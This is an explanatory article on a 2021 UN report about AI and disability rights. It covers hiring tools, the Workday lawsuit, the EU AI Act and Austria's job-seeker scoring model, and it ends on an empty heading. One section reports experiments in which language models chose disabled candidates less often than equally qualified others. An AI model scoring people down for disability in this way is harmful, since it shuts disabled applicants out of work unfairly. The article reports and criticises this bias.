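# Gerard Quinn's UN report on automated decisions in hiring, welfare and public services

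## What the report is and which areas it covers

*Rights of persons with disabilities* is a United Nations report on how artificial intelligence (AI) affects the rights of disabled people. It is dated 28 December 2021, and Gerard Quinn, an Irish professor of law, presented it to the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva on 14 March 2022. Its 20 pages cover hiring, benefits, schools, health care, credit, elections and weapons. Much of the text concerns automated decision-making, in which a machine decides alone or a person largely accepts its output. According to Quinn, an official's signature makes little difference if the official accepts the result uncritically.

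The Council appointed Quinn in October 2020 as Special Rapporteur on the rights of persons with disabilities. The post dates from 2014, according to *Rights of persons with disabilities* (2024) by Quinn's successor, Heba Hagrass. A Special Rapporteur is an independent expert who reports to the Council on one subject. These experts are not UN staff and receive no salary, according to UN News in *From 'media deserts' to the invisibility of women* (2026). Quinn could ask to visit a country, write to its government and publish recommendations, but could not require anyone to act on them.

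To prepare the study, Quinn sent a questionnaire to governments, national human rights institutions, UN agencies, civil society groups, businesses and disabled people's own organisations, and received 35 contributions. The rest of the material comes from law and computing journals, campaign groups, UN bodies and some journalism. Quinn made no country visits in 2020 or 2021 because of the pandemic. He tested no systems and did not estimate how many people they had harmed. He acknowledged that researchers had produced little detailed assessment of how AI affects the world's roughly one billion disabled people, and he wanted to start an informed debate. The report is more a survey of risks than a set of findings, and the sources in its footnotes vary widely in strength.

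### The Convention and reasonable accommodation

Quinn assesses AI under one treaty, the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (the Convention). The UN adopted it in 2006, and 193 states are now parties, according to UN Geneva's *Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities Concludes Thirty-Fourth Session* (2026). The Convention has no article on AI, but its duties are general enough to cover it. Article 4 obliges states to eliminate disability discrimination by any "private enterprise" as well as by public bodies, so a government's responsibility extends to the companies that build and buy AI software.

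The Convention's idea of equality is called "inclusive equality", and it often requires more than identical treatment. If an office gives every visitor the same printed form, for example, a blind visitor cannot fill it in. Reasonable accommodation is an adjustment made for one disabled person so that they can exercise a right or do a job on equal terms. Under the Convention, refusing a reasonable adjustment is a form of discrimination.

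Automated systems are poorly suited to this duty because they apply the same rules to everybody. The Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, the expert body that monitors the Convention, describes accommodation as an individual process that requires a close look at one person's circumstances. If the duty began only when a disabled person came forward, a developer could design, sell and install a system without considering adjustments. Quinn therefore argues that the duty "may have an anticipatory dimension". An organisation that can reasonably foresee that a tool will affect disabled people should consider what adjustments they might need before any of them comes forward. His examples are AI tools for screening and interviews, and biometric identity checks.

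The "may" in that phrase is important. Quinn cites the Committee for the individual character of accommodation but cites no authority for the anticipatory part. The two ideas are in tension, because an organisation cannot tailor an adjustment to a person who has not yet arrived. It can prepare the means of adjusting, such as another route through the process and a member of staff with the power to offer it. Read that way, the argument is sensible, though it remains Quinn's reading of the treaty.

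Quinn also separates discrimination from accessibility, which is whether disabled people can use a technology. He considers accessibility important, but his main concern is how AI tools affect the people they are used to assess. For example, an online form can work with a screen reader and still send the applicant's answers to a scoring tool that marks them down.

### Four causes of harm

Quinn concludes that the harm comes from unrepresentative data, a lack of transparency, failure to provide reasonable accommodation and a lack of effective remedies.

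Bias can enter through training data, the past records that developers supply to a system. The software learns which features went with which outcomes, then looks for the same features in new cases. If disabled people are missing from the records, the software learns a norm that excludes them, and if the records contain prejudiced decisions, it learns the prejudice. Quinn's example is an image search for "athlete", which he says is unlikely to return pictures of disabled athletes, though he offers no test of a search engine to support this.

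Secrecy makes the fault hard to find. Companies conceal how their systems work to protect intellectual property, only people who read code can follow the parts that are visible, and machine learning can produce a process so complex that any human would struggle to follow it. Data protection can make this worse, because organisations sometimes delete personal data or never collect it, and it is then nearly impossible to establish whether the system treated disabled people differently. Quinn also points to clauses in the US-Mexico-Canada and Britain-Japan trade agreements that keep traded digital products confidential. To counter this secrecy, he proposes using article 30 of the Convention, under which states must ensure that intellectual property law is not an unreasonable barrier to accessing cultural materials. He suggests that its logic could be extended beyond them, which would go further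 than the law does now.

Quinn returns most often to reasonable accommodation, the adjustments made for a disabled person. A human assessor who has doubts about a disabled person can ask what adjustment would resolve them, but no one asks when a system issues a score before any such conversation. In *Opening remarks* to a conference of the Convention's parties, Quinn (2023) called reasonable accommodation the "jewel in the crown" of international disability law and warned that machine-based decisions can side-step it altogether.

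Remedies fail because people are often unaware that the technology is operating in the background, as Quinn put it in the same speech, so they do not learn of the disadvantage and cannot challenge it. In the report he found only a handful of formal complaints, investigations or lawsuits over disability discrimination by AI. We would expect few complaints if Quinn is right about secrecy, but also if the harm were rare. Only access to the systems and their results could show how common the harm is.

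Many developers would address these problems by collecting more representative data. Quinn recommends that companies make their data more representative of disability and involve disabled people from the earliest stage of design, but he has two doubts about relying on better data. First, disability is harder to record than age because it is fluid and takes very many forms. He calls a fully representative data set "challenging, but not impossible". Second, he wants developers to examine the decision-making process as well. That seems right, because adding more disabled people to a set of unfair past decisions would give the software more examples of the unfairness to learn from.

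### Areas other than work and benefits

The report covers employment in the most detail. Its passages on social benefits are short and do not mention any specific system. Quinn covers the other areas briefly, usually describing a benefit and a risk in a paragraph or two.

Biometric identity checks, which recognise people by their fingerprints, faces or other bodily features, can give legal proof of identity to people who have none, and with it access to schools, health care and voting. But they exclude disabled people who cannot use the scanner if the authority offers no alternative. These points are fairly well sourced. Quinn cites a 2018 journal article on the accessibility of biometrics and World Bank guidance on identity schemes, and notes that the Bank had spoken directly with disabled people in West Africa, where such schemes were under way.

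In education, AI could provide one-to-one tutoring and lessons that adapt to the pupil. Quinn warns against using the same tools to justify teaching disabled pupils separately. He also reports "growing evidence" that AI is deciding how educational opportunities are distributed, citing one reply to his questionnaire and a link to the website of Chile's school admissions system. He does not explain how that system disadvantages disabled children, so the claim is hard to assess.

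AI could also help to diagnose illness, recommend treatment and bring specialist advice to people who cannot easily reach it. Quinn cites a World Health Organization warning that systems trained mostly on patients in rich countries may perform poorly elsewhere. He adds that a health system could program its software to cut costs in ways that harm disabled patients, but gives no example. He also warns that faulty risk assessments can lead insurers to refuse cover or raise premiums without explanation. His source is a European consumer federation's position paper about consumers in general, from which he infers that disabled people, who are already on the margins of the insurance market, are likely to be affected.

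The lending example is the most precise of these. Quinn cites a 2021 article by Reuben Binns and Reuben Kirkham in a computing journal for the finding that machine-learning models had linked correct capitalisation in loan applications with creditworthiness. Capitalisation is a proxy here, a recorded trait that stands in for something the lender cannot see directly. The link may hold for most applicants, perhaps because careful writers are careful with money. But a person whose disability affects how they type or spell may leave out capitals for reasons unrelated to repaying a loan, and the model would still mark them down. This can happen even if nobody has entered disability into the system. Quinn writes that the pattern "might contribute" to unfair credit scores, but he documents no refused loan.

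Quinn says home-care robots could help disabled people live independently, citing a European association of disability service providers. He also says the robots could give providers a reason to withdraw human carers, leaving people isolated and in poorer mental health. His source for that risk is a 2017 European Parliament resolution on robotics. The resolution shows that legislators were worried, but it is weaker evidence than a study of people living with such robots would be.

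Quinn is most concerned about face and emotion recognition. He lists conditions that face analysis may handle badly, including Down's syndrome, cleft lip and albinism, and says it may also fail blind people and anyone who behaves unexpectedly, for instance by turning away from the camera. Software that reads emotions may misinterpret autistic people or those who have had a stroke, Parkinson's disease or Bell's palsy. The same problem arises when employers analyse faces in job interviews. In schools, emotion recognition can reveal pupils' learning disabilities, a privacy risk that Quinn takes from a report on the Chinese market by the campaign group Article 19. The list of conditions is based on a 2019 paper by Anhong Guo and colleagues, subtitled "a research roadmap", and Quinn's wording is suitably cautious. He is bolder when he asserts "documentary evidence" that some algorithms judged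 disabled people untrustworthy because of their faces, but he gives no footnote for this claim.

In response to this concern, Quinn makes the report's most far-reaching proposal, which is that states consider a moratorium on the sale and use of the AI systems with the greatest risk of discrimination until adequate safeguards are in place. The moratorium "may include" face and emotion recognition. He also asks states to consider delaying any deployment of these technologies until they have completed a full audit together with disabled people's organisations. This is milder than a ban, since a system that passed the audit could go ahead. But systems would be checked before they were sold, instead of after a victim complained, as is usual. Since victims can seldom complain, by Quinn's account, this is a logical remedy even where the evidence of actual harm is incomplete.

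Security checkpoints use the same technology, and mistakes there can be dangerous. A system that looks for threatening faces may misjudge a disabled person's reactions. Quinn also raises the risk that an autonomous weapon would mistake an assistive device for a threat. On the positive side, he mentions efforts to use AI to support disabled refugees and prevent trafficking. For elections, he sees gains in accessible online voting and voter education, but also a danger that governments will use AI surveillance to discourage political participation. He cites no source for the risks in these three settings. These risks are only reasonable inferences from how the technology works.

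### The debate in the Council

Most speakers welcomed the report, according to UN Geneva's meeting summary, *Human Rights Council Discusses Artificial Intelligence*. But one regretted that its theme was far removed from the lives of millions of people without food or water, let alone digital technology, and thought the Council should prioritise the sectors that affect disabled people's daily lives. The objection has some force. Other speakers pointed out that 80 per cent of disabled people live in low-income countries, while most of the examples in Quinn's report come from wealthier ones.

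In his closing remarks, Quinn told the Council that the technology offered poorer countries unparalleled opportunities to "leapfrog" obstacles to development and could narrow the divide between town and country. This explains why AI might matter to a poor country, but not why it should come before water. The World Health Organization's warning about systems trained on rich countries' data is also a reason to doubt that leapfrogging will be easy. Quinn then proposed closer work between designers and civil society and intellectual property rules that allow more transparency, and he challenged designers to build tools that find reasonable accommodations instead of bypassing them.

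The International Lesbian and Gay Association (ILGA) made a narrower criticism. Its *Statement by International Lesbian and Gay Association* (2022) supported the report's attention to overlapping forms of discrimination but objected, correctly, that the report does not mention LGBTI people. Quinn names only indigenous people, migrants, minorities, women, children and older persons among those with disabilities who have a right to take part in decisions. ILGA warned that systems that infer sexual orientation or gender identity could expose disabled LGBTI people to surveillance by the relatives and care providers they depend on, and that biased profiling could affect insurance cover for trans people's hormone treatment.

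### What followed at the UN

UN bodies have since taken up the subject, but they have mostly shifted the focus to access. *Rights of persons with disabilities and digital technologies and devices* (2025), a study by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), summarises Quinn's warnings about exclusion and discrimination in one paragraph and then deals mainly with issues such as affordability, training and awareness. These belong to the "traditional digital inclusion agenda", which Quinn had expressly distinguished from his own in the 2023 speech.

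AI was one of the main themes when the Convention's parties met in June 2025, according to the European Disability Forum's *Conference of State Parties to the CRPD*. In its background note for the round table, *Leaving no one behind* (2025), the UN Secretariat cited Quinn on unrepresentative data and repeated the concern about face recognition. It also acknowledged that statistics and evidence-based studies on AI and disability were still scarce, more than three years after Quinn had called for them. The Secretariat recommended that states strengthen their laws against discrimination and require accessible design when they buy AI, but it did not recommend a moratorium or reasonable accommodation.

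The UN Human Rights Council addressed technology again in *The rights of persons with disabilities* (2026), its resolution 61/9 of 30 March. Mexico and New Zealand had submitted the draft, which covered the design and use of AI systems, according to CADE's *UN Human Rights Council considers resolution on disability and digital technologies* (2026). That August, a UN official described the resolution to the Committee and stressed its call on states to ensure affordable and accessible technology, transport and housing, as transcribed in the United Nations' *843rd Meeting, 35th Session* (2026).

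Quinn also asked the UN to use its Disability Inclusion Strategy to require that any AI the organisation buys or uses be disability-inclusive. A new version, the UN Chief Executives Board's *United Nations Disability Inclusion Strategy 2.0 (2026-2030)* (2026), appeared in May 2026. It adds indicators on resource tracking, digital accessibility, and disability data and evidence, but none on AI. The procurement indicator requires that relevant purchases be accessible and "not create new barriers", which is broad enough to cover an AI system. However, the strategy's digital benchmark is a web accessibility standard, which can be used to check whether a disabled person can operate a website but not whether the software behind it scores that person unfairly.

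Quinn's most specific request was that the Committee consider a general comment on states' obligations regarding AI and their duty to regulate private companies. General comments guide states on how to interpret the Convention. The Committee has not adopted one on AI, and nothing in its announced work for 2026 suggests that it has begun. In March it set up a working group to prepare a general comment on international cooperation. In August it adopted three others, two on emergencies and one on political participation, according to UN Geneva's *Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities Commemorates the Twentieth Anniversary* (2026). At the anniversary event that closed the session, one speaker urged that disabled people take part in shaping AI.

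The UN's shortage of money may explain some of the delay. The International Disability Alliance, a network of disabled people's organisations, says a general comment usually involves a public day of discussion and then a consultation on a draft. The financial crisis cut the Committee's meeting time in 2026 to five weeks, when it already had a growing backlog of state reports to review.

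## How software screens job applicants

Quinn argues that AI can exclude disabled people at every stage of hiring and after they are hired. The only system he names is the one Austria's employment agency uses to score job seekers. His main sources on recruitment are a report by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, and a magazine article about campaigners' worries, so he gives better evidence of how exclusion could happen than of how often it does. An imaginary applicant illustrates the process. She is blind, uses a screen reader (software that reads on-screen text aloud), and is applying for an accounting job after nine months off work for cancer treatment.

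### From the résumé to the workplace

Gerard Quinn's UN report describes screening software trained on records of employees whom the employer considered successful, including their education, work history and even interview recordings. If the employer has hired few blind people, or few people with long absences from work, a blind applicant or one with such absences will resemble these employees less and may score lower. The records also contain nothing about how well a rejected applicant might have worked with a workplace adjustment. A developer could address this at the outset by asking which features the job really requires and leaving out the rest.

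Next, the software scores her résumé. A gap or a missing internship can lower her score. She can add a sentence about her treatment or describe equivalent experience, but Quinn says a human almost never reads such explanations, though he gives no figure. Having a recruiter read the explanation before the score counts would be an inexpensive accommodation.

Some tools compare applicants with the job posting rather than with past staff. One is Candidate Skills Match, from the American personnel software company Workday. According to a court's description in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, it extracts skills from the posting and the applicant's materials and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". If that description is right, a nine-month gap in employment might not affect the result.

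A chatbot asks a job applicant screening questions. If her screen reader cannot read the chat window, she cannot answer, and she drops out before any software has scored her. An accessible chatbot or a telephone call with a recruiter would solve the problem.

An online test may use speed as a measure of skill. Suppose it has 30 questions and a 30-minute limit, and a blind applicant needs 20 seconds longer to hear each question through a screen reader than a sighted applicant needs to read it. She loses ten minutes, so her score partly reflects her use of a screen reader. Extra time would correct that. It would help less with the personality tests and games that Quinn also describes, which assess traits such as impulsivity, emotional stability and attention span. A short attention span may be part of a person's disability, so the employer would have to ask whether the job requires a long one.

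Video interview software may score applicants on eye contact and vocal enthusiasm. A blind applicant may not look at the camera. Quinn says developers typically build these tools without testing them on disabled people, so a low score can eliminate her before a human interviewer meets her. The obvious accommodation is to have a person interview her instead.

HireVue, an American video-interview company and one of the best-known vendors of screening software, announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing candidates' faces. Quinn's report, dated eleven months later, mentions neither the company nor the change. His warning about facial analysis still applied to any vendor that kept the practice. HireVue also continued to analyse candidates' speech, which raises similar problems for people who are deaf or have speech impairments.

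In March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union and other lawyers filed a complaint with Colorado's civil rights agency and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission for a deaf Indigenous woman who worked for the software company Intuit and had sought a promotion. She alleged that Intuit refused her request for human captioning in a HireVue interview, then turned her down and advised her to practise "active listening". Both companies denied wrongdoing, and HireVue said Intuit had not used its AI scoring in that interview. If so, a biased score did not cause the rejection, but the alleged refusal of captioning would still matter.

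If the imaginary applicant gets the job, software may monitor her pace. If her target is based on sighted colleagues' speed, the time her screen reader takes would make her look slow, unless a manager could adjust the target. Quinn cites "emerging evidence" that monitoring systems flag disabled workers more often than their colleagues. His source is a 2020 report on workers' experiences by the Trades Union Congress, Britain's union federation, and he gives no numbers.

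### Experiments with language models

Quinn wrote his report before employers could screen résumés with large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Researchers can test these models directly by changing only what a candidate reveals about disability and checking whether the model's choice changes.

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, tested 29 models on 177 occupations that cover nearly half of US employment. They generated candidates from public labour-market data, gave each one measurable qualifications, and stated the candidate's sex, race and disability status. Models trained to follow instructions chose disabled candidates about 6 per cent less often than otherwise identical candidates without a disability, although some models favoured disabled candidates. The instruction-trained models also chose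 women 13 per cent more often than men, and Black candidates 8 per cent more often than white ones.

Much of the penalty came from alignment, the later stage of training that adapts a model to human norms and preferences. Wang and colleagues compared ten models before and after this stage and found that it worsened the disability penalty by 152 per cent, while increasing the advantages for women and Black candidates. They suggest that the alignment data include too little about disability. In the safety portion of the data for Olmo-3, a model family whose training data are public, content advocating equality for disabled people was 34 per cent rarer than similar content about gender and 40 per cent rarer than similar content about race. The explanation is plausible, but this evidence comes from a single model family.

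The result for missing information is the most relevant to the imaginary applicant. Alignment introduced a further penalty of about 7 per cent for disabled candidates whose profiles contained no work experience. The figure does not apply directly to her, because she has a nine-month gap rather than an empty work history. But it suggests that a model may rely more on its associations with disability when it has less information about a person.

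Human employers may discriminate against disabled applicants much more than the models do. Wang and colleagues estimate that disabled candidates received 41 per cent fewer positive responses in earlier experiments that sent employers applications from equally qualified people. The comparison is rough, because the models made simulated choices from tidy profiles, while the employers believed they were responding to real applications. A minority of employers account for much of the human discrimination, so a rejected applicant may do better elsewhere, but if most employers used similar models, she could face the same small penalty at each of them.

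Disclosing a disability can hurt an applicant's chances. In *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025) had five small language models choose among three candidates with the same name, sex, race and qualifications. One said they had a disability, one said they had none, and one declined to answer. Over about 102,000 trials covering 16 occupations, all five models favoured the candidate who said they had no disability. Two models chose the candidate who declined to answer more often than the one who disclosed a disability, but GPT-4o mini did the reverse. In one explanation, the Mistral model inferred that the candidate without a disability had "built a career without needing accommodations" and might therefore be more adaptable.

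The experiment exaggerates the problem in one respect. The model had to choose between otherwise identical people, so even a slight preference could decide almost every case. Real candidates differ in many other ways that would also affect the choice. The experiment also used bare profiles instead of résumés. Still, it suggests the easy precaution of keeping disability information from the model, since employers often collect it on a form separate from the résumé.

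In an older experiment with full résumés, published in 2024, Kate Glazko and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare a résumé with a version that added disability-related achievements, including an award and a scholarship. The model ranked the enhanced résumé first in only 15 of 60 trials. Written instructions to avoid bias and to value disability raised that to 37. The experiment tested one model at one time, and models change quickly. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models with 24,024 pairs of applications each and found that the direction of racial bias had reversed between the 2023 and 2024 generations. They did not test disability, but an employer should not assume that an audit of last year's model holds for this year's.

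These experiments show that language models can treat disability as a disadvantage even when qualifications are equal. The experiments tested general-purpose models, though, not the commercial products employers buy, which may use other methods.

### Quinn's remedies and the cost of disclosure

Quinn's first remedy is an alternative test that does not restrict applicants' opportunity to use their skills. He adds that employers should give equal weight to results obtained with an accommodation. This is essential, because an untimed test is of little use if a recruiter discounts its result. An alternative test works best for a skill that the employer can measure in two ways, such as accounting. "Vocal enthusiasm" may not be such a skill, in which case it is better to stop scoring it.

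Quinn also proposes a hiring track without algorithms for "a certain percentage of all candidates". He says this could help remove bias and stigma, presumably because nobody could tell from the track alone that a candidate was disabled. He does not explain how an employer would choose the candidates. If the employer picked a tenth of them at random, the software would still screen nine in ten disabled applicants. If anyone could ask for the track, a disabled applicant could use it without giving a reason, but the places might run out.

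A larger problem is that the human reviewers on the other track may discriminate more than the software does. If the 41 per cent and 6 per cent estimates are roughly right, a reviewer who learns of a disability could leave the applicant worse off. The human track makes most sense for applicants whom the software cannot assess at all, such as someone shut out by the chatbot, and its reviewers would need clear criteria. Random selection would at least let the employer compare the software's choices with those of people, provided the employer also had reliable information on disability.

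Quinn also wants developers to involve disabled people in testing. This would quickly expose an unreadable chatbot or an impossible time limit. It would be much less likely to reveal a 6 per cent difference in selection, which no small panel of testers could distinguish from chance, so developers also need large statistical tests.

Whether an applicant must disclose a disability depends on the remedy. Someone who wants extra time usually has to tell the employer that she needs it, but may not have to give her full diagnosis. She need not disclose anything if the chatbot is accessible, the test is untimed for everybody, or all candidates may ask for a human reviewer. It is therefore safer to start with these general changes and make individual adjustments for needs they do not meet. Quinn also suggests that AI could flag when someone needs an accommodation, subject to that person's privacy.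 Privacy matters here because software that can infer a need for help from a person's data could use the same inference to reject them.

Quinn asks vendors for accessible information about how their systems work and for effective ways to obtain redress outside court, alongside legal remedies. He does not describe how the out-of-court process would work. To use it, an applicant would need to know that a tool had assessed her, which company made it, and what it had done with her application. The lawsuit against Workday shows that these facts are hard to obtain even in court.

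### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley sued Workday in February 2023. He is a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, according to Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers using Workday's tools and that all of them rejected him. The court dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let him argue disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification.

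Workday does not employ these applicants, so they first had to show that they could sue it. In July 2024 the court held that they had plausibly described the company as an agent of the employers. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, explains the court's distinction using the court's example of a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everybody over 40, the company that made it takes no part in the decision. The applicants say Workday's tools reject some candidates and recommend others, which is work that a recruiter would traditionally do.

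The claim closest to Quinn's concerns comes from Jill Hughes, a cancer survivor with asthma who joined the case later. HR Dive (2026) reported that Judge Rita Lin dismissed her disability claim in March 2026 because it contained "no factual allegations" about how Workday's products discriminated against people with physical disabilities. The judge allowed her to amend it. Her new complaint alleges that the tools can detect gaps in employment, medical leave, and patterns consistent with treatment and recovery, which often accompany conditions such as cancer and asthma.

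These would be proxies for illness, much as correct capitalisation was a proxy for creditworthiness in Quinn's lending example. The software would not distinguish the imaginary accountant's nine months of treatment from nine months of being unable to find work.

Workday objected that Judge Lin had not given permission for this new theory. On 22 June 2026 Lin held that the allegations fell within the permission to amend, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. This procedural ruling did not decide whether Workday's tools use medical leave as a proxy, whether they harmed Hughes, or whether such a practice would be unlawful.

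Workday denies the allegations. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a spokesperson says that the tools do not make hiring decisions, that customers keep full control, and that the software assesses qualifications for the job without taking account of race, age, disability or other protected traits. The last point does not fully answer Hughes, because a tool can ignore disability and still penalise a gap in employment caused by it, especially if it treats continuous work as a qualification. But Hughes still has to show that Workday's tools do this, and the evidence is hard to get.

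In 2026 the court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, finding that Workday did not control the data and could not freely access them. Strydom reports that the court also ruled that legal privilege protects the company's bias tests of Candidate Skills Match. Both decisions may be sound law, but they leave applicants without two of the best sources for a statistical comparison. This resembles the lack of transparency that Quinn described, although the obstacles here come more from contracts and legal privilege than from the complexity of machine learning.

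The applicants asked in September 2026 to proceed as a class action, with proposed classes for race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed the request on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It argued that different companies had built the three disputed features and that each customer configures them. It also argued that the applicants report the same outcomes at the 112 employers that had switched on a feature as at nearly 500 that had not. If accurate, that comparison would weaken the claim that the software caused the rejections, but it is Workday's summary of its opponents' evidence, and no court has tested it. Judge Lin will hear the arguments on 9 March 2027.

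More than 15,000 people have joined a separate collective action in the same case, but it covers only age, and no equivalent group exists yet for disability. Private lawsuits also matter more in the United States now because President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, as described in Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Applicants can still bring disparate impact claims themselves, but they have to find the evidence and pay for the experts.

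### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts more of the burden on companies before anyone complains. It classifies systems as high-risk if they filter job applications, evaluate candidates or monitor workers, or if public authorities use them to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. Developers of these systems must manage risks, check their data for bias, keep technical records, meet accessibility requirements and make human oversight possible. Employers and authorities must assign competent people to that oversight and tell applicants or claimants that a high-risk system is in use. Public authorities must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

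These duties would help with the secrecy that Quinn criticises, because the imaginary applicant would at least learn that software had assessed her. But she would get the explanation only after a rejection. To have the test adjusted beforehand, she would rely on a separate EU directive from 2000, which requires employers to provide reasonable accommodation.

The part of the Act closest to Quinn's proposed moratorium is its ban on inferring emotions from faces, voices or other biometric data at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines extend the ban to job candidates. An employer in the EU therefore may not use software to judge an applicant's enthusiasm from her voice, but may still use it to time her test.

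The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Under the original Act, the high-risk duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those for hiring and benefits systems to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

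## How Austria scored job seekers to ration support

Quinn cites a tool that Austria's public employment agency developed for judging employability. He writes that it sometimes gave disabled candidates a negative weighting, and that the agency gave them less help in finding work as a result. His source is a 2019 article by Nicolas Kayser-Bril of the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. The developer's documents confirm the negative weighting. The loss of support is less certain, because the agency never introduced the tool nationally. Quinn adds in a footnote that, according to the Austrian Ombudsman, the tool's use had been suspended until a court ruled on it.

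### How the model sorted people

The agency, Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), began planning the system in 2015. Unemployment had risen sharply after the financial crisis, money was short, and the agency thought its programmes were becoming less effective, according to *Statistical Profiling as a Targeting Tool* (Eppel, Huemer and colleagues, 2025), an evaluation from the Austrian Institute of Economic Research (WIFO). AMS hired a Viennese research firm, Synthesis Forschung, to build a statistical model. The result was the Labour Market Chances Assistance System (AMAS), which Austrians usually call the AMS algorithm.

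The firm set out its method in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018). The model used a client's sex, age group, citizenship, education, type of occupation, caring duties (counted only for women), local labour market, and record of work and unemployment over the previous four years. It also used health impairment, but only as a yes or a no, so a bad back and blindness would count the same if the agency had recorded both as impairments. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) noted in *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023) that the model ignored motivation, debt, addiction and housing.

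The model used these inputs to predict each client's chances of finding work in the short and long term. The short-term prediction was the chance of spending at least 90 days in unsubsidised work over the next seven months, and the long-term prediction was the chance of at least 180 such days over the next two years. Clients with a short-term chance above 66 per cent went into the high group, those with a long-term chance below 25 per cent went into the low group, and everyone else went into the middle group. Fixed rules also placed every client with a job offer in the high group and kept anyone under 25 out of the low group.

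AMS planned to give the high group little support, assuming they would soon find work anyway. The middle group would get the most intensive counselling and full access to costly programmes such as training and wage subsidies. The low group would mainly get a cheaper counselling service run by outside organisations, with workshops and help with skills and health problems. This service was voluntary and prioritised stabilising people's personal situations over finding them work quickly. Eppel and colleagues say that this focus on the middle group was unique internationally. Other countries have mostly used such predictions to find the people most at risk of long-term unemployment and help them sooner.

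### What a health impairment did to the score

Holl and colleagues published one of the model's equations, for the short-term chance of a client who has just become unemployed. It works like a points system. Each trait adds or subtracts a fixed amount, and a formula converts the total, s, into a chance between 0 and 100 per cent:

chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A young Austrian man with only compulsory schooling, a steady work record in services and a home in a favourable region scores 0.10, which gives him a 52 per cent chance of finding work. A health impairment subtracts 0.67, lowering his score to −0.57 and his chance to 36 per cent. Being a woman subtracts 0.14, and being 50 or older subtracts 0.70. The public argument in Austria was largely about the penalty for women, but the penalty for impairment was nearly five times as large.

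Subtracting 0.67 roughly halves a person's odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). The effect on their support depends on their starting chance. If someone's short-term chance would be 70 per cent without an impairment, halving their odds of 70 to 30 lowers it to 54 per cent. That moves them out of the high group and, unless their long-term chance is very poor, into the middle one, where they would get more support. If someone's long-term chance would be 35 per cent, halving the odds lowers it to 21 per cent, which moves them from the middle group to the low one and cuts their access to costly programmes. The long-term example is only an illustration, since Holl and colleagues did not publish that equation and the effect of impairment in it may differ.

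Deleting the health question would not have removed the disadvantage, because the equation also subtracts 0.74 from anyone who spent less than three-quarters of a 1,370-day period in regular work. For the young man in the example, that alone cuts the chance from 52 to 35 per cent. The imaginary accountant's nine-month gap would not trigger the penalty if she had worked the rest of the time, but a gap of a year would. The work record is thus a possible proxy for illness, and AMS told Austria's equal-treatment ombud that a client's past employment was the strongest factor in the model.

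The agency may not have intended to use the equation in the final version of the system. Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, describe the system as a set of 96 such equations (logistic regressions) for different periods, durations of unemployment and types of client. According to Eppel and colleagues, the final version instead grouped past clients who shared the same traits and used the proportion who had found enough work as a new client's chance. If 40 of 100 similar clients had found enough work, the new client's chance would be 40 per cent.

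This version based a disabled client's chance on how earlier clients with an impairment and otherwise the same traits had fared, rather than applying a fixed penalty. The effect of impairment could therefore be larger than in the equation for some people and smaller for others. When a group was too small, the model dropped traits one at a time until it had enough cases, and for some rare combinations it may have dropped impairment.

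The predictions were fairly accurate by the developer's measure. Among 440,000 cases with complete records, the model put 4 per cent in the low range at the start of unemployment, and 85 per cent of those predictions were right. In the other 15 per cent, about 2,600 cases, the client found at least six months' work within two years. The low range held 45 per cent of cases after a year of unemployment and 65 per cent after two. Holl and colleagues give separate accuracy figures for men, women and some provinces, but none for people with health impairments, so readers cannot tell from the document whether the model was wrong about disabled clients more often.

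### Whether disabled people lost support

AMS began testing the system in November 2018, according to Allhutter and colleagues. The test was a voluntary pilot, and advisers would not have had to use the scores until January 2021, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, a trade-press account of the final ruling. The data protection authority stopped the project before then.

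Eppel and colleagues write that the agency had not applied the profiling and that the profiling had not influenced who got which programme. That rules out an effect on the people in their study, who were unemployed between 2014 and 2017, before the pilot began, but it does not show what happened in 2019. Allhutter and colleagues studied the system during the pilot but had to work from documents, because it was still unclear how advisers would use the scores. An adviser in the pilot may have steered a disabled client away from a course because of a low score, but there is no documented case. Quinn's statement that the weighting resulted in less support therefore goes beyond the evidence.

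His concern about the plan itself was reasonable. Eppel and colleagues reconstructed the three groups for 2014 to 2017 and found 28 per cent of unemployed people in the low group, 59 per cent in the middle and 13 per cent in the high one. Many people in the low group had health problems, which were rare in the high group. Many more disabled clients therefore stood to lose support by being in the low group than the few who would have gained it by dropping out of the high one.

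It is harder to judge how much support the low group would have lost. PPC Land reports that the group would have kept access to 90 to 95 per cent of support measures and lost only expensive specialised training. Eppel and colleagues describe a larger shift, with costly training and employment programmes going mainly to the middle group. The accounts may differ partly in what they count, since a client can remain eligible for most measures and still receive much less money. People in target groups defined by federal programme rules would also have stayed eligible whatever their score, which might have protected some disabled clients.

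### Predicting who will find work and whom support will help

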